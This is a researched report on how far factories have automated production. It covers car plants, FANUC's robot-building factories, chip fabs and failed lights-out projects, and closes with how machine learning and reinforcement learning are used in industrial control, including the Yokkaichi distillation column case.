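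Reported automation rates for Xiaomi's plant differ, presumably because some cover only key processes. Guides told visiting diplomats that "all critical processes" in the body shop were fully automated, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2025), and The EV Report cites factory representatives for a figure of 100% across more than 200 key processes. The News Wheel's *Xiaomi’s Beijing Plant Produces One EV Every 76 Seconds at Full Speed* gives close to 90% for the body and paint shops. Zeekr's welding section was already "fully automated" when production began with a little over 300 robots, according to EV Design & Manufacturing, and it has since added some 500 more.

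Published automation figures for Hyundai's small plant in Singapore differ. Singapore EDB, the government agency that promotes investment, reports 67% for manufacturing and 68% for logistics, while InsideEVs' *Take A Look Inside Hyundai's Robot-Filled Singapore Ioniq 5 Factory* says that robots do 60% of the tasks. Neither source specifies the total on which its percentages are based.

| Plant | Robots | People | Cars a year | Published claim | What the claim covers |
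|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr, Ningbo | over 800 | 1,700 or 2,500 | 300,000 | "almost complete" lights-out | the welding shop |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | about 1,000 | not given | one every 76 seconds | 100% | over 200 "key" processes |
| Hyundai, Georgia | 850 | over 3,800 at the end of 2025 | 500,000 planned | nearly double the group's other plants | final assembly |
| Hyundai, Singapore | over 200, including vehicles | 100 | 30,000 | 60% or 67% | "tasks" or "manufacturing" |

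Labour hours per car are harder to present misleadingly. If Zeekr's employees work 2,000 to 2,500 hours a year (one of the plant's forklift drivers described 12-hour shifts), the plant uses between 11 and 21 hours of labour per car. That is well below the 30 hours usual at older Western plants, but far from zero. Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, employs over 6,000 people to make about as many cars as Zeekr's. Part of the difference in labour may again come from how many parts each plant buys ready-made.

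### Volkswagen's Hall 54 and General Motors

Volkswagen made the first large attempt to automate final assembly in the early 1980s, after its managers had concluded that Japanese carmakers owed their lead to robots. In 1983 the company opened Hall 54 in Wolfsburg, where machines did 25% of final assembly when the world average was below 5%. Robots there fitted drive belts, pushed fuel lines into the tunnel under the floor, bent brake lines into place, and mounted the exhaust, battery, tank, engine and gearbox.

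The hall needed 85 line operators with a year and a half of extra training, 130 maintenance workers, and 60 people who only fed parts to the machines. Employment in this assembly work fell from 5,000 to 4,000. The lines kept stopping, although engineers had hoped that faults would now be rare. One of those responsible said that the robots worked only when everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and parts from the press shop, the body shop and outside suppliers often did not. If a screw had a badly cut thread, a worker would have thrown it away and taken another, but the robot drove it in anyway. A monitoring system then detected the fault, a red lamp came on and the line waited for a person.

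Small faults can stop a whole line because its stations depend on one another. If each of 20 automatic stations works 99% of the time, and any stoppage halts them all, the line runs about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With 100 such stations, it runs 37% of the time. Buffers of waiting cars between stations reduce the effect, but they take up space and cost money. A station staffed by people rarely stops for a bad screw, so workers keep small errors from adding up.

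By 1986 Volkswagen had decided that sensors good enough to cope with such errors cost too much and that simpler solutions would do. It had meant 25% automation to be only a beginning, but it dropped the goal of full automation and spoke of extending automation where a particular problem called for it. It kept the robots. A guide told Heßler in 2014 that about 30% of the work in Hall 54 was automated, some five percentage points more than three decades earlier. Fiat had a similar experience at its highly automated plant in Cassino, where stoppages were frequent and productivity and quality fell short of expectations.

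General Motors went further but achieved less. Under chairman Roger Smith, it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, partly because of the same belief about Japan. Its showpiece, the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots for welding, painting and assembly. The Wall Street Journal reported the next year that robots there had sprayed paint on one another and smashed into cars, and that the plant was making 30 to 35 cars an hour instead of the planned 60. Managers moved some of the painting to an older plant.

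Meanwhile GM was running an unplanned experiment in Fremont, California, where it had reopened a closed plant with Toyota in 1984 as a joint venture called NUMMI. The plant had fairly ordinary equipment and many of its former workers, but used Toyota's way of organising work. In 1987 it needed 19 hours of labour per car for a standard set of tasks, according to *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990). A conventional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, had needed 31 hours in 1986, and Toyota's own Takaoka plant had needed 16.

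### Comparing plants

That book reports the broadest comparison of car plants so far, a survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of about 90 assembly plants around the world. After the researchers adjusted for car size and for the work each plant bought in, automation accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity. The most automated plant, in Europe, used machines for 48% of all assembly steps, including welding and painting. It needed 70% more labour for the standard tasks than the most efficient plant, in Japan, which had automated 34% of steps. Badly organised high-tech plants tended to add about as many technicians and service workers as they removed from the line.

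The survey is more than 35 years old, and the robots it covered had very limited vision. It also provides little evidence about final assembly, because almost no plant had automated much of that work at the time. But it weakens the reasoning behind Hall 54, since most of the Japanese lead came from things other than robots.

Wages also affect how much a plant automates. Each automated step saves roughly the same amount of labour, but more awkward steps need more expensive machinery, so total cost is usually lowest short of full automation. In the 2000s, Volkswagen built the same generation of Golf with robots at many assembly stations in Wolfsburg and by hand at the corresponding stations in Uitenhage, South Africa. A station-by-station costing of the German line suggested that Volkswagen had automated too much even in Germany, and that returning some stations to manual work would make two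 of the line's three sections cheaper. If so, some work remains manual partly because automating it costs more than paying workers, and cheaper robots or scarcer workers would reduce the amount of manual work.

US employment figures are consistent with slow automation. Car assembly plants in the US employed more than 300,000 workers in 1985 and more than 280,000 in 2025, according to federal data in AJC's report. The country makes roughly as many vehicles as it did in 1985, though today's are larger and more complicated.

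### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla, which had bought the Fremont plant in 2010, tried again there in 2017. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted a factory so automated that it would look like an "alien dreadnought". He promised 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that year, but Tesla made 2,425 in the last quarter.

Musk later described several of the causes. A complicated network of conveyors that was supposed to bring parts to the line did not work and was removed. A robot that laid a fibreglass mat on the battery pack kept failing to pick up the fluffy material or putting it in the wrong place. Engineers then tested whether the mat reduced noise in the car, found that it made no difference, and removed it from the design. Tesla replaced other machines with people and added an assembly line with much simpler equipment in a tent beside the factory. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week in the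 last week of June 2018, six months late. That April, Musk had written that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that humans were underrated.

The failure involved soft parts and the coupling between stations, as the one in Hall 54 had 34 years earlier. Tesla kept its heavily automated welding and painting, and its later plants also rely on large castings to reduce the number of welds.

Tesla's newest line uses the "unboxed" process, which the company presented to investors in March 2023 and chose for its Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel. Workers and robots finish the front, rear, sides and floor as separate modules, with the seats already bolted to the floor, and join them at the end. This gives robot arms much more room than reaching through the door openings of a closed shell, and the car also has few variants and fewer parts. Tesla forecast costs up to 50% lower,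 and Musk has spoken of eventually making a car every ten seconds, compared with 76 seconds for Xiaomi. The design removes real obstacles to automation, but the wiring is as soft as before. Tesla also missed its last targets, so the new ones are weak evidence of what the line will achieve.

### Will a fully automated car plant open by 2030?

Gartner (2025) predicted in December that at least one carmaker would fully automate vehicle assembly by 2030, citing the fact that 12 of the 25 leading carmakers were already piloting advanced robotics in their factories. Two of its analysts, Marco Sandrone and Pacheco, gave more detail to the trade paper Automotive News in January 2026. Sandrone said that only wiring harnesses and interior components were still hard to automate fully (Smy, *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030*). Pacheco expected an American or Chinese company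 to be first, and thought that displaced workers could move into maintenance, logistics and inspection. Fabio Hölscher of the stock research firm Warburg Research called a robot-only plant in China by 2030 "not unrealistic" (Mulach, 2026, *Robot-only car factories could be here by 2030*).

Pilots at twelve companies show that carmakers are interested, but they are little evidence of whether the robots can fit a wiring harness. Volkswagen, Fiat and General Motors were all past the pilot stage in 1985. Gartner's announcement also predicts that the share of carmakers with strong growth in AI spending will fall from over 95% to 5% by 2029, because most will be disappointed. Both predictions could come true if the winner is among the few that persist. Pacheco says that a carmaker that wants to approach 100% automation must design the car for assembly by robots. A new model usually takes some years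 to develop, so that work would have to be under way by now.

Most people who run car plants expect something more modest. Roach does not see the need for human skill with soft parts "going away". Michael Nikolaides, who heads BMW's production network, says the company aims to redefine jobs, not remove people. Jörg Burzer, when he was production chief at Mercedes-Benz, expected "at least some" humanoid robots in production around 2030. Geiger doubts that automation pays where there are many variants or the task is delicate. *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth* (Nieves, 2026) adds to these cases the launch of new models, when engineers are still adjusting every process, and unexpected defects.

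All of these people have a stake in the question. Gartner sells advice to technology executives, who have more reason to buy it if upheaval is near. So does the Boston Consulting Group. Its think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, lists Tesla among the failures but still argues that abandoning lights-out factories would be a mistake, because robots are becoming cheaper and more adaptable. On the other side, Erik Nieves runs Plus One Robotics, which sells warehouse robots that call on human supervisors when they get stuck. Hyundai has promised Georgia 8,100 jobs by 2031 in return for incentives worth about 2.1 billion dollars, so its managers would find it hard to say that robots will soon replace the workers. But Hyundai also owns most of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which gives it a motive to praise robots.

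The best technical reason to take the forecast seriously is that robots with learned control can now handle cables, as the soldering cell in Pohang does. That cell failed at about 0.6% of its cable operations. At that rate, if a car needed 100 such operations, nearly half of all cars would leave the line with at least one fault. Robots would have to fail far less often, or detect and correct their own failures, before a plant could do without people at this step. Learned control is improving quickly enough that both are possible within four years, but each would also have to work at line speed.

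A narrow version of the forecast therefore seems plausible. A Chinese or American company could build one simple model, with few options and a harness designed for robots, on a line with no assembly workers. Carscoops, reporting the same analysts' views, describes American plants reaching this point while people still work elsewhere in the building. Such a line would automate assembly but leave most of the upkeep to technicians. It would also depend on suppliers. Making wiring harnesses remains one of the most manual jobs in the industry, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, so the first car built on such a line will probably contain several kilometres of wire that people bundled and taped at another factory.

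## Factories that run unattended, including those that make robots

The best-known factories without people belong to FANUC, a Japanese company that has made more industrial robots than any other. In its robot factories near Mount Fuji and at Tsukuba, robots assemble more robots. According to the usual account, they build 50 robots per 24-hour shift and can run for 30 days unsupervised. The trade news site Manufacturing Dive repeated both figures, and Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) gave them as "one estimate".

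### The origin of FANUC's month without people

Both figures appeared in a June 2003 article in the American magazine Business 2.0, which also said FANUC had run a lights-out factory since 2001. Gary Zywiol, a FANUC vice president, told the magazine that "we turn off the air conditioning and heat too". The month-long figure probably comes from robot cells that could run unattended for 720 hours (30 days), which FANUC began using in 2002, according to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). In such cells, robots load metal parts into machine tools, which cut them to shape. Later accounts seem to have turned a month of unattended cutting into a month of unattended robot building.

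The figure of 50 a day is also out of date. According to the IFR, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month, or more than 260 a day, when it reached its 750,000th around 2021. Its factories had capacity for 11,000 a month.

Jonathan Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, describes a FANUC plant in Oshino where only four workers per shift supervise the robots that make robots. The FANUC group had 10,113 employees in March 2025, up from 6,327 nine years earlier. Many of them design, sell or repair machines. Although FANUC is one of the most automated manufacturers, more than 2,300 of its people provide service and support to customers worldwide, about as many as a large car plant employs.

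### What robots, workers and suppliers do at FANUC

Robots do most of the work on motors, the most numerous major parts of a robot arm. FANUC (2026) reports that robots in its factories run the die casting, take parts out of the presses and measure them, and load shafts and flanges into lathes. Other robots assemble, test and pack the finished motors. The amplifiers that drive the motors are assembled and tested without manual steps. Robots also do much of the assembly of new robots, which automatic carriers then take to a test area, where they run continuously before shipment.

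The newest of these plants opened fully in June 2024. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes an automated process from the supply of material to shipping, including changing the jaws that grip the workpiece and refilling the cutting fluid, two set-up jobs that usually need a person. Seisanzai Japan's *FANUC increases servomotor productivity by 20% by construction of the new plant* (2019) gives the planned cost of the building alone as 12 billion yen, for a capacity of 150,000 motors a month.

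People do more of the work on FANUC's other machines. They assemble the spindles of its small machining centres alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* also shows workers and collaborative robots together fitting the heavy parts of its plastic-moulding and wire-cutting machines. FANUC uses these products to make robots. Its machining centres cut motor parts, its moulding machines make plastic parts for robots, and both contain FANUC motors and controls. The company thus has a small loop of machines making machines, though people still work at several points in it. This loop goes beyond NASA's Phase A, which is assembly from supplied parts.

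Some of the work of making robots has also been hard to automate. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the plant that cuts the metal parts of its robots, where self-driving carriers link every stage and robots pick raw parts out of disordered bins. It lists visual inspection and the inspection of screw threads as continuing problems. Twenty years after Zywiol's remark about turning off the air conditioning, FANUC controls the temperature and humidity in this plant, partly to prevent heatstroke among workers, and has improved the ventilation in its motor parts plant for the same reason.

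FANUC's list of factories includes no foundry for the heavy castings in its robots' arms, and no plant for chips, bearings or magnets. Like most of its rivals, it buys precision gearboxes from the Japanese company Nabtesco. Producing the goods and services FANUC buys emits more than 11 times as much greenhouse gas as its own operations, including the electricity they use. Emissions are a poor measure of labour, but the ratio suggests that much of the heavy processing happens elsewhere.

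In a call with investors in July, FANUC (2026) reported long delays in obtaining semiconductors, electronic components and mechanical parts. Its robot factories had spare capacity, but the delays had lengthened delivery times, and some Chinese customers had bought from competitors instead. Three months earlier, FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference* (2026) described a worldwide search for lubricants, thinners and paint, which its automated robot production still needs. The company was searching because the conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies of materials made from oil.

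The Swiss company ABB uses similar methods at the $150 million robot factory it opened in Shanghai in December 2022. Self-driving carriers move parts between separate cells, and robots do much of the handling and screwdriving. FANUC's next project outside Japan is an 840,000-square-foot building in Michigan that could be used to make robots. FANUC America (2026) expects it to add 225 jobs.

Makers of humanoid robots have started with more manual production. Agility Robotics announced a factory in Salem, Oregon, in 2023 with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year and more than 500 workers. Figure, a Californian company, announced a line for 12,000 a year in March 2025 and said that its own humanoids would help to assemble others. Both announcements described plans, and many headlines would describe a humanoid as "building robots" even if it only carried boxes to a workstation in its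 maker's factory. Making humanoids also requires ordinary machine tools. FANUC attributes its surge in Chinese orders for machine controls partly to the machining of parts for humanoid robots.

### From one night to one month

A machining cell left alone overnight needs a stock of raw parts, space for finished ones, spare cutting tools, and a way to remove metal shavings. It stops when any of these runs out, or when a fault occurs that it cannot clear. Running for a month is far harder than running for a night. Suppose a cell gets through 95% of its 12-hour nights without stopping, and faults occur at random. It would then get through a 30-day month, which is 60 such stretches, only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰).

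FANUC's Tsukuba plant limits the effect of small failures. If a camera fails to find a part, the system automatically repeats the step instead of stopping. The plant has 13 groups of four to six machine tools, each with four to six robots, so a stoppage in one group leaves the other twelve running. A new plant of the Japanese machine-tool maker Okuma collects shavings and handles cutting oil automatically, and can run unattended for up to 72 hours, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019).

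Small companies have run machines unattended at night for decades. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes ABA-PGT, a plastics company in Connecticut, where 14 moulding machines made gears in the dark and workers collected them in the morning. Its president, Samuel Pierson, had tried this in 1974 but gave up because the machines could not stay precise for hours. When better machines arrived in the 1990s, he put them in a separate building to stop people from fiddling with them. Pierson thought workers' small adjustments kept a faulty process going and hid the cause of the fault, so it was better to find a stopped machine in the morning and repair it properly. Engineers at Volkswagen's Hall 54, by contrast, learned how valuable such adjustments had been.

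Fabco-Air, a maker of pneumatic parts in Florida, has run lathes through nights and weekends for about 20 years. Day-shift workers set up each job and check that it runs. At night, according to Machine Design, robots collect the parts, cameras measure them, and the system corrects for tool wear. At first, an automatic phone call woke an employee whenever a machine stopped. Operators now check an app and decide whether the fault requires driving to the plant. A small machine shop described in The Wall Street Journal's article lost a quarter's profit when a die broke one night while a machine was bending an expensive alloy. The shop had no alarm for that fault, and workers arrived to find parts all over the floor.

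Running a night shift without people costs relatively little because the day shift prepares everything, but removing the day shift is more expensive. Steve Ward, a manager at IBM, told The Wall Street Journal that in the 1980s he and his colleagues imagined assembling computer printers without people, but found that getting the last person out "cost a ton of money". An expert quoted by Assembly Magazine says the last 30% of operators are the expensive ones to remove, and sees no business case for doing so in plants that assemble cars, aircraft, furniture or appliances.

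### Shavers, controllers and phones

Philips makes electric shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands, on lines with 128 robot arms. The nine workers usually described as the only ones left there check quality at the end of the process. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter who visited in 2012, reported several dozen workers per shift across the whole factory, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand. The Drachten site employs roughly 2,000 people in all, including many product developers. Philips ran the Drachten and Zhuhai plants at the same time, so assembly by hand must still have been worthwhile at Chinese wages of that time.

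One of the robots at Drachten bends two connector wires in three places and slips them into tiny holes. This is easier than handling a car's wiring harness, because the wires are short and stiff and the holes are always in the same place.

Siemens's electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, makes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), including those that run its own lines. In 2014 Siemens reported that machines handled about 75% of the work there and that the plant made 12 million products a year. After a worker placed a bare circuit board on the line, machines did nearly everything until dispatch. The defect rate was around 12 per million. Since 1989 the plant had increased its output about eightfold with the same floor area and roughly the same number of employees, around 1,200.

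Amberg makes about 1,000 product versions, which suggests that unattended production doesn't require a single standard product. But the circuit boards are all the same kind of flat, rigid object, and a placement machine needs only a different program and different reels of components to switch between them. Siemens did not aim for a plant without workers, and it credited employees' suggestions with about 40% of each year's productivity gains.

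Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping, a district of Beijing, opened in 2024. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about 330 million dollars) and has 11 lines that can make 10 million phones a year. Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories* (2026) reports that the plant makes a phone every second with no humans on the floor, but its capacity works out to one every three seconds, or one every 35 seconds on each line. Xiaomi claims 100% automation only for "key" processes, as it does at its car plant. At full capacity, the plant would make about 6% of the roughly 170 million phones Xiaomi sells a year. Contract manufacturers make most of the others.

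Spread over ten years of full production, the investment comes to 24 yuan, or a little over three dollars, per phone. The cost is low because the plant makes little of the phone. Screens, chips, cameras and batteries arrive finished from other companies, whose factories have many more workers. Open Magazine also counts the electronics manufacturer Foxconn among the companies with lights-out lines, and reports that it replaced over 60,000 workers at Kunshan, near Shanghai. A local official gave that figure in 2016, when the workforce had fallen from 110,000 to 50,000.

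### Why chip plants still need thousands of people

A modern chip plant, or fab, automates the movement of goods more fully than any of these. It processes wafers, silicon discs 30 cm across that each carry hundreds of chips, and keeps them in sealed pods of 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods between machines, and software decides which machine comes next. A wafer may go through a thousand steps in three months without anyone touching it. Besides saving on wages, fabs had strong reasons to automate this work. People shed dust that ruins chips, a full pod weighs eight or nine kilograms, and sending a pod to the wrong machine destroys valuable work.

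The people in a chip fab are there to maintain the machines. An etching machine removes material from the wafer with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that also eats away the inside of the chamber. After a set number of wafers, technicians open the chamber, replace worn rings and seals, clean it, pump out the air and run test wafers until the results are right. A large fab has more than a thousand machines, each with its own maintenance schedule, and their manufacturers keep engineers nearby.

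Process engineers in chip plants spend much of their time finding tiny deviations and tracing them to a gas valve, a batch of chemicals or a drifting sensor, because small error rates compound over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would survive (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At one in ten thousand, 90% would. According to Automation World, undiagnosed faults in a chip plant can quickly ruin millions of dollars' worth of components.

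TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. It expected its first three fabs in Arizona, planned at 65 billion dollars, to provide about 6,000 jobs, or one for every 11 million dollars invested. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips, has 56 lights-out factories and employs over 90,000 people. Fabs have almost eliminated handling, which occupies most factory workers elsewhere, but they still need a large skilled workforce. They are the clearest evidence that automating production work does not also automate upkeep. Chips would also be the hardest part for a self-sustaining industry to produce.

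### Adidas's Speedfactories and the Craftsman plant

Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, in 2016 and near Atlanta, Georgia, about a year later. It wanted to make running shoes close to European and American customers, and to bring new designs to shops within days or weeks instead of the many months it took with suppliers in Asia. Each factory had a target of 500,000 pairs a year and about 160 jobs. Together they would have made about 0.25% of the company's 400 million pairs.

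In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both Speedfactories within six months and pass some of the technology to two suppliers in Vietnam and China. It said this made better economic sense and would let it use the technology for more kinds of shoe. The Speedfactories could make only a narrow range of running shoes with knitted uppers and foam soles. Other types, such as leather shoes with rubber soles, need different joining methods. The Speedfactories also had to compete with suppliers that had spent decades refining manual production and were close to the companies that make the materials. Laces are soft, like car cables, and in 2017 Kasper Rorsted, then the chief executive, had told the Financial Times that nobody had a robot to put them into shoes. He did not expect full automation within five to ten years.

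Adidas wanted the Speedfactories so that it could change designs quickly, but their equipment suited a stable product made in large numbers. At 500,000 pairs a year, each factory also made few shoes to spread the cost of its machines over.

Stanley Black & Decker's product looked much easier to automate. In 2019 the American toolmaker announced a $90 million plant in Fort Worth, Texas, to make Craftsman wrenches, ratchets and sockets, which are rigid, simple and sold by the million. It expected automation to bring costs in line with China's and planned for about 500 workers. In March 2023 it announced that the plant would close, eliminating about 175 jobs.

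Stanley Black & Decker presented the closure as part of a cost-cutting programme. Former employees told reporters that the new forging and machining equipment had never worked reliably, and that few of the tools had reached shops. The plant also started up during the pandemic, which made it harder everywhere to commission new machinery. The evidence doesn't show with confidence how much each factor contributed, but the case is more troubling for advocates of lights-out factories than Adidas's, because the product had the features that usually make automation succeed. The company tried new machines, a new building and a new workforce at the same time, and based its cost target on a competitor that already had a working process. The BCG Henderson Institute lists the Adidas and Stanley Black & Decker cases, along with Tesla's, among the prominent efforts that have cast doubt on lights-out factories.

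### The four questions, case by case

| Factory | Execution: who does the physical steps? | Decision: who decides how? | Upkeep: who maintains and repairs? | Origin: who makes the equipment and inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Machines for most parts and much of robot assembly; people share the work on other products | Fixed programs, with cameras to locate parts | People, with some automatic set-up | FANUC makes its own robots, motors and controls; suppliers provide chips, gearboxes and magnets |
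| Philips, Drachten | Machines for most assembly | Mainly fixed programs | People | Outside robot makers and part suppliers |
| Siemens, Amberg | Machines for about 75% of the work | Programs that people write and improve | People | Siemens makes the controllers; suppliers provide most other equipment |
| Xiaomi, Changping | Machines for "key" processes | Software, under human supervision | People, helped by automatic fault detection | Xiaomi designed much of the equipment; suppliers make the main phone parts |
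| Large chip fabs | Machines for almost all processing and transport | Software for routing, engineers for settings | Thousands of technicians and engineers | Specialist machine makers around the world |
| Adidas Speedfactories (closed) | Machines for some stages, people for others | Programs for a few designs | People | Outside machine makers and material suppliers |
| Craftsman, Fort Worth (closed) | Machines for forging and machining, unreliably | Programs | People | Outside machine makers and steel suppliers |

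These factories differ mostly in how they carry out production. In all seven, people do the upkeep, and none makes all of its equipment. FANUC comes closest to doing so because its products are factory equipment.

The five that lasted make small, rigid products in very large numbers, so each machine stays busy and its cost is spread over many units. Most had run the process for years with people before removing them, and they could change the product to suit the machines. FANUC designs its products around standard modules and automated assembly, and attributes much of its profit to decisions at the design stage. Amberg and Fabco-Air show that automated factories can handle variety if a change of version requires only a new program and perhaps different tools. By contrast, a new shoe often requires a new way of joining materials.

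Designing a product for robots to assemble also makes it easier for people to assemble, which can remove the reason for buying the robots. In the 1980s IBM designed a printer, the Proprinter, with few parts that snapped together so that robots could build it, but a person could also assemble one by hand in a few minutes. This was probably part of what Ward meant when he said that IBM gained more from easier assembly than from eliminating the last worker.

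Almost all the figures for the successful factories come from the companies that own them, which choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in the results. FANUC and Siemens, for example, sell the equipment used in their plants. Companies also tend to report their longest run, such as 720 hours, without the typical time between stoppages, and they seldom include contractors in their staff counts. The failures became known mainly because Adidas and Stanley Black & Decker had heavily publicized their plants. Companies that put workers back on a line rarely announce it, so the success rate of attempts at lights-out production is unknown.

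Surveys avoid some of this selection, but the companies behind them can also have an interest in the results. A survey by the consultancy A.T. Kearney and Drishti, which sold software for analysing manual assembly work, found that people still performed 72% of manufacturing tasks, according to Assembly Magazine. The most useful figures would be total hours of human work per product, including work by maintenance contractors and visiting engineers, and the average time a line runs before someone has to step in. The records behind Fabco-Air's phone app for operators must include something like the second figure, but companies rarely publish such records.

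## How much of factory control is done by AI

Most factories that run unattended use fixed programs. Models trained on data are used much more in some parts of factory control than in others. Engineers divide control into layers, each slower than the one below it.

### The layers of control

The lowest layer switches motors, clamps and valves within a fraction of a second. In car plants, PLCs do this. Refineries and chemical plants mostly use a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that does similar work for hundreds or thousands of valves. Its basic tool is a feedback formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of such systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If *e* is the gap between the target and the measured value, the controller sets its valve to *ae* + *b*∫*e* d*t* + *c* d*e*/d*t*. The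 first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has lasted, and the third to a gap that is growing or shrinking. An engineer chooses the constants *a*, *b* and *c*, and the formula involves no machine learning.

A supervisory system above this shows operators the state of the plant, raises alarms and passes targets down. Some process plants add advanced process control (APC) at this level, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID targets accordingly. Engineers usually fit the model to measurements from the plant and then leave it unchanged, so APC is somewhere between a fixed program and AI control.

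Scheduling software assigns orders to machines for the coming hours and days, and planning software sets what to make and buy over weeks or months. Both still rely mainly on written rules and mathematical optimisation, though learned models often supply the forecasts. Learned models are least common in the lowest layer of control, where a mistake can break a machine before anyone notices.

A fixed program can run without people, and a well-tuned PID loop can work for years without adjustment. People write and change the programs, and do the jobs that no program handles well.

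### Inspection, failure prediction and scheduling

Camera inspection was one of the first factory control jobs to go to learned models. An older system might count the dark pixels in one area of an image and reject the part if the count is above some limit. That finds a missing screw, but it confuses a scratch on brushed metal with the texture around it. A learned model trains on images of good and bad parts, or on good parts alone because defects are rare. It then scores how unusual each new image is. Someone still has to choose the score at which the machine rejects a part.

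If one part in 1,000 is defective, an inspection model that catches 99% of the defects but also rejects 1% of the good parts will reject 99 bad parts and 999 good ones out of 100,000. A person or a second test must then sort the rejects, or the factory must throw away about ten good parts for every bad one. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that training is also expensive. Inspection models therefore suit plants that make many identical parts. A workshop making small batches to order may never collect enough images to train one.

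Failure prediction often starts from vibration. When a ball in a bearing rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it gives the housing a small knock. In a bearing with nine balls, on a shaft turning 25 times a second, this happens roughly 90 times a second. A fixed rule can detect that frequency. A learned model can combine it with temperature, motor current and the machine's history to estimate how far the machine has drifted from normal. Such models have few failures to learn from, because well-run plants replace bearings before they fail. Even when a model predicts a failure correctly, a technician still has to fit the new bearing.

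Scheduling is difficult because jobs can be ordered in so many ways. Ten jobs that each pass through five machines have up to (10!)⁵ possible orderings, or about 6 × 10³². Factories therefore use simple rules, such as taking the most urgent job first, or software that searches for a good schedule in the time available. A machine-learning scheduler is trained in a simulated factory, where it chooses the next job whenever a machine becomes free and is penalised for late orders. Once trained, it can respond almost instantly to a breakdown, but it may need retraining for new products or machines.

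### A learned controller, step by step

AI comes closest to controlling production directly when it chooses process settings. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions earn the highest total reward. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one such controller in unusual detail. It ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany. The network has a boiler, two gas engines that produce both heat and electricity, a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge, and a buffer tank that it cannot control directly.

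Every three minutes, the controller observes:

- three temperatures in each tank, and the total demand for heat
- which units are on, and how long the engines have been running
- the factory's electricity use, its operating mode and current energy prices

It can then set the boiler and each of the two engines to off or to one of two running levels, and set the storage tank to charge, discharge or do nothing. That makes 81 combinations, minus any that would switch off an engine within three hours of starting it.

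The reward falls as spending on gas, electricity and maintenance rises. It also falls when the water is too cool, when a unit switches on, and when an engine's run is too short. People had to decide how many cents to deduct for each degree the water is too cool, and they used the behaviour of the existing rule-based program as a guide.

If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85°C during production, the PLC's rule-based program takes over from the learned model until the temperature is back in range. The PLC, not the learned model, controls the pumps and valves at all times.

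The controller trained in a simulation that engineers had adjusted to match the real network. Over 90 simulated days, its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the old rule-based program. Over three real days, it cost slightly more than the old program (8.6 cents against 8.3) and was less energy-efficient. The water fell short of its target temperature by 3.5°C, against 1.1°C under the old program. Only carbon emissions improved, by about 1%. The real test was short and the two runs started from different tank temperatures, but the controller did much worse than in simulation.

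The controller also learned to leave one engine off the whole time and to keep switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, without taking advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of forecasts and the weighting of the reward. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. At three minutes a step, a day is 480 steps. With a factor of 0.99, a saving made a day later would count for less than 1% of the same saving made now (0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008), so training would barely reward storing heat for it.

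### Thirty-five days at Yokkaichi

The best-known industrial case of AI control began in January 2022, when a reinforcement learning model took over a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from liquids with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022.

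The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level while the column uses as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. ENEOS Materials chose the column because PID and APC had not coped with it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

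Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the model on it. They then checked what the model would have done in past incidents. For six months the model only made suggestions, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that it set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the model off at any time and return to normal operation.

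The model ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Operators were nervous at first because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the model keeps the level within 5% of the target, and that plant staff would like 2%.

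After almost a year, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the companies adopted the model permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reported that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The figure covers only that steam, not the plant's total. According to Sakura, the model had been in use for more than four years by 2026.

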